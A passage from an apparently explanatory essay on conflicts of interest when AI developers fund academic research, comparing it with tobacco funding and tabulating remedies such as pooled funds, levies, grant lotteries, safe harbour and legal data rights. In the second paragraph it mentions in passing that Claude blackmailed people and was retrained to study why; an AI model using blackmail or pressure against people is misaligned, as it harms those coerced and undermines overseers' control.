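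The argument depends on how a company behaves. Callender means industries that suppress research, attack scientists and work through front groups, and he accepts that a drug company's interests can coincide with the public's. AI developers have done some worrying things, such as OpenAI's threat to take shares from former employees who criticised it, but no court has found that any of them committed a fraud like the tobacco companies' fifty-year one. Gilmore and colleagues would apply the argument to more companies, because they hold that the conflict comes from a company's need to make profits and that the product only determines how much harm results. On that view, AI developers have the same kind of conflict as cigarette makers, but so does every drug company whose trials patients rely on.

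A complete ban would also do more harm to research in AI than it did in tobacco. Scientists could study smoking without a cigarette company's help, because smokers and cigarettes were everywhere. Nobody outside Anthropic could have retrained Claude to find out why it blackmailed people. If journals refused to publish such work, the companies would put it on their own websites, where much of it appears already, and it would get less outside review. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also reject a complete separation, because collaboration gives academics data they couldn't otherwise get and helps their ideas reach products.

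A university that turns down a developer's grants could still get access to its models, either by buying credits like any other customer or by accepting access on published terms that protect the right to publish. A narrower ban on funding also makes sense for people whose judgement others rely on, such as evaluators who report on whether a model is safe, journal editors, and advisers on regulation. METR has shown that a well-known organisation can afford to refuse the money, but a doctoral student who turns down a fellowship worth $66,000 over four months may have nothing to replace it.

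### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | What it helps with | What it leaves open | Record | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Detecting all four problems | Prevents none of them | Many ties go undeclared; peer reviewers' ratings did not change | Paperwork; possible distrust of sound work |
| Pooled fund with opposed sponsors | Altered results and selection | Part of the agenda; access | Confirmed a finding that was unwelcome to industry | Slow; needs a sponsor with different interests |
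| Foundation with one donor | Little, unless the donor shows restraint | All four problems | Undeclared funding and a poor reputation in tobacco | Damage to grantees' credibility |
| Industry levy | Selection, agenda and reliance on voluntary gifts | Access; political influence | In use for tobacco research in California | Needs legislation |
| Grants that ignore company-funded work | Selection | Agenda and access | Worked in a simulation | Hard to enforce; may penalise former fellows |
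| Lottery among good proposals | Selection | Questions nobody proposes; access | Several funders use it; none has tested it against company influence | Some better proposals lose |
| Safe harbour | Fear of lawsuits and lost accounts | Money; unreleased models | Mostly voluntary promises | Harder to tell researchers from criminals |
| Legal right to data | Dependence on a company's permission | Money; faulty data | New in the EU, with one large fine | Risks to privacy and trade secrets |
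| Refusal | Dependence on money, and selection through grants | Access | Some universities and journals apply it to tobacco | Less research, especially by people with few other options |

Most arrangements address either researchers' funding or their access to AI models, but not both. An independent fund whose researchers had a legal right to examine the models would address both, but it would need a government willing to pay for it and to overrule companies' objections.
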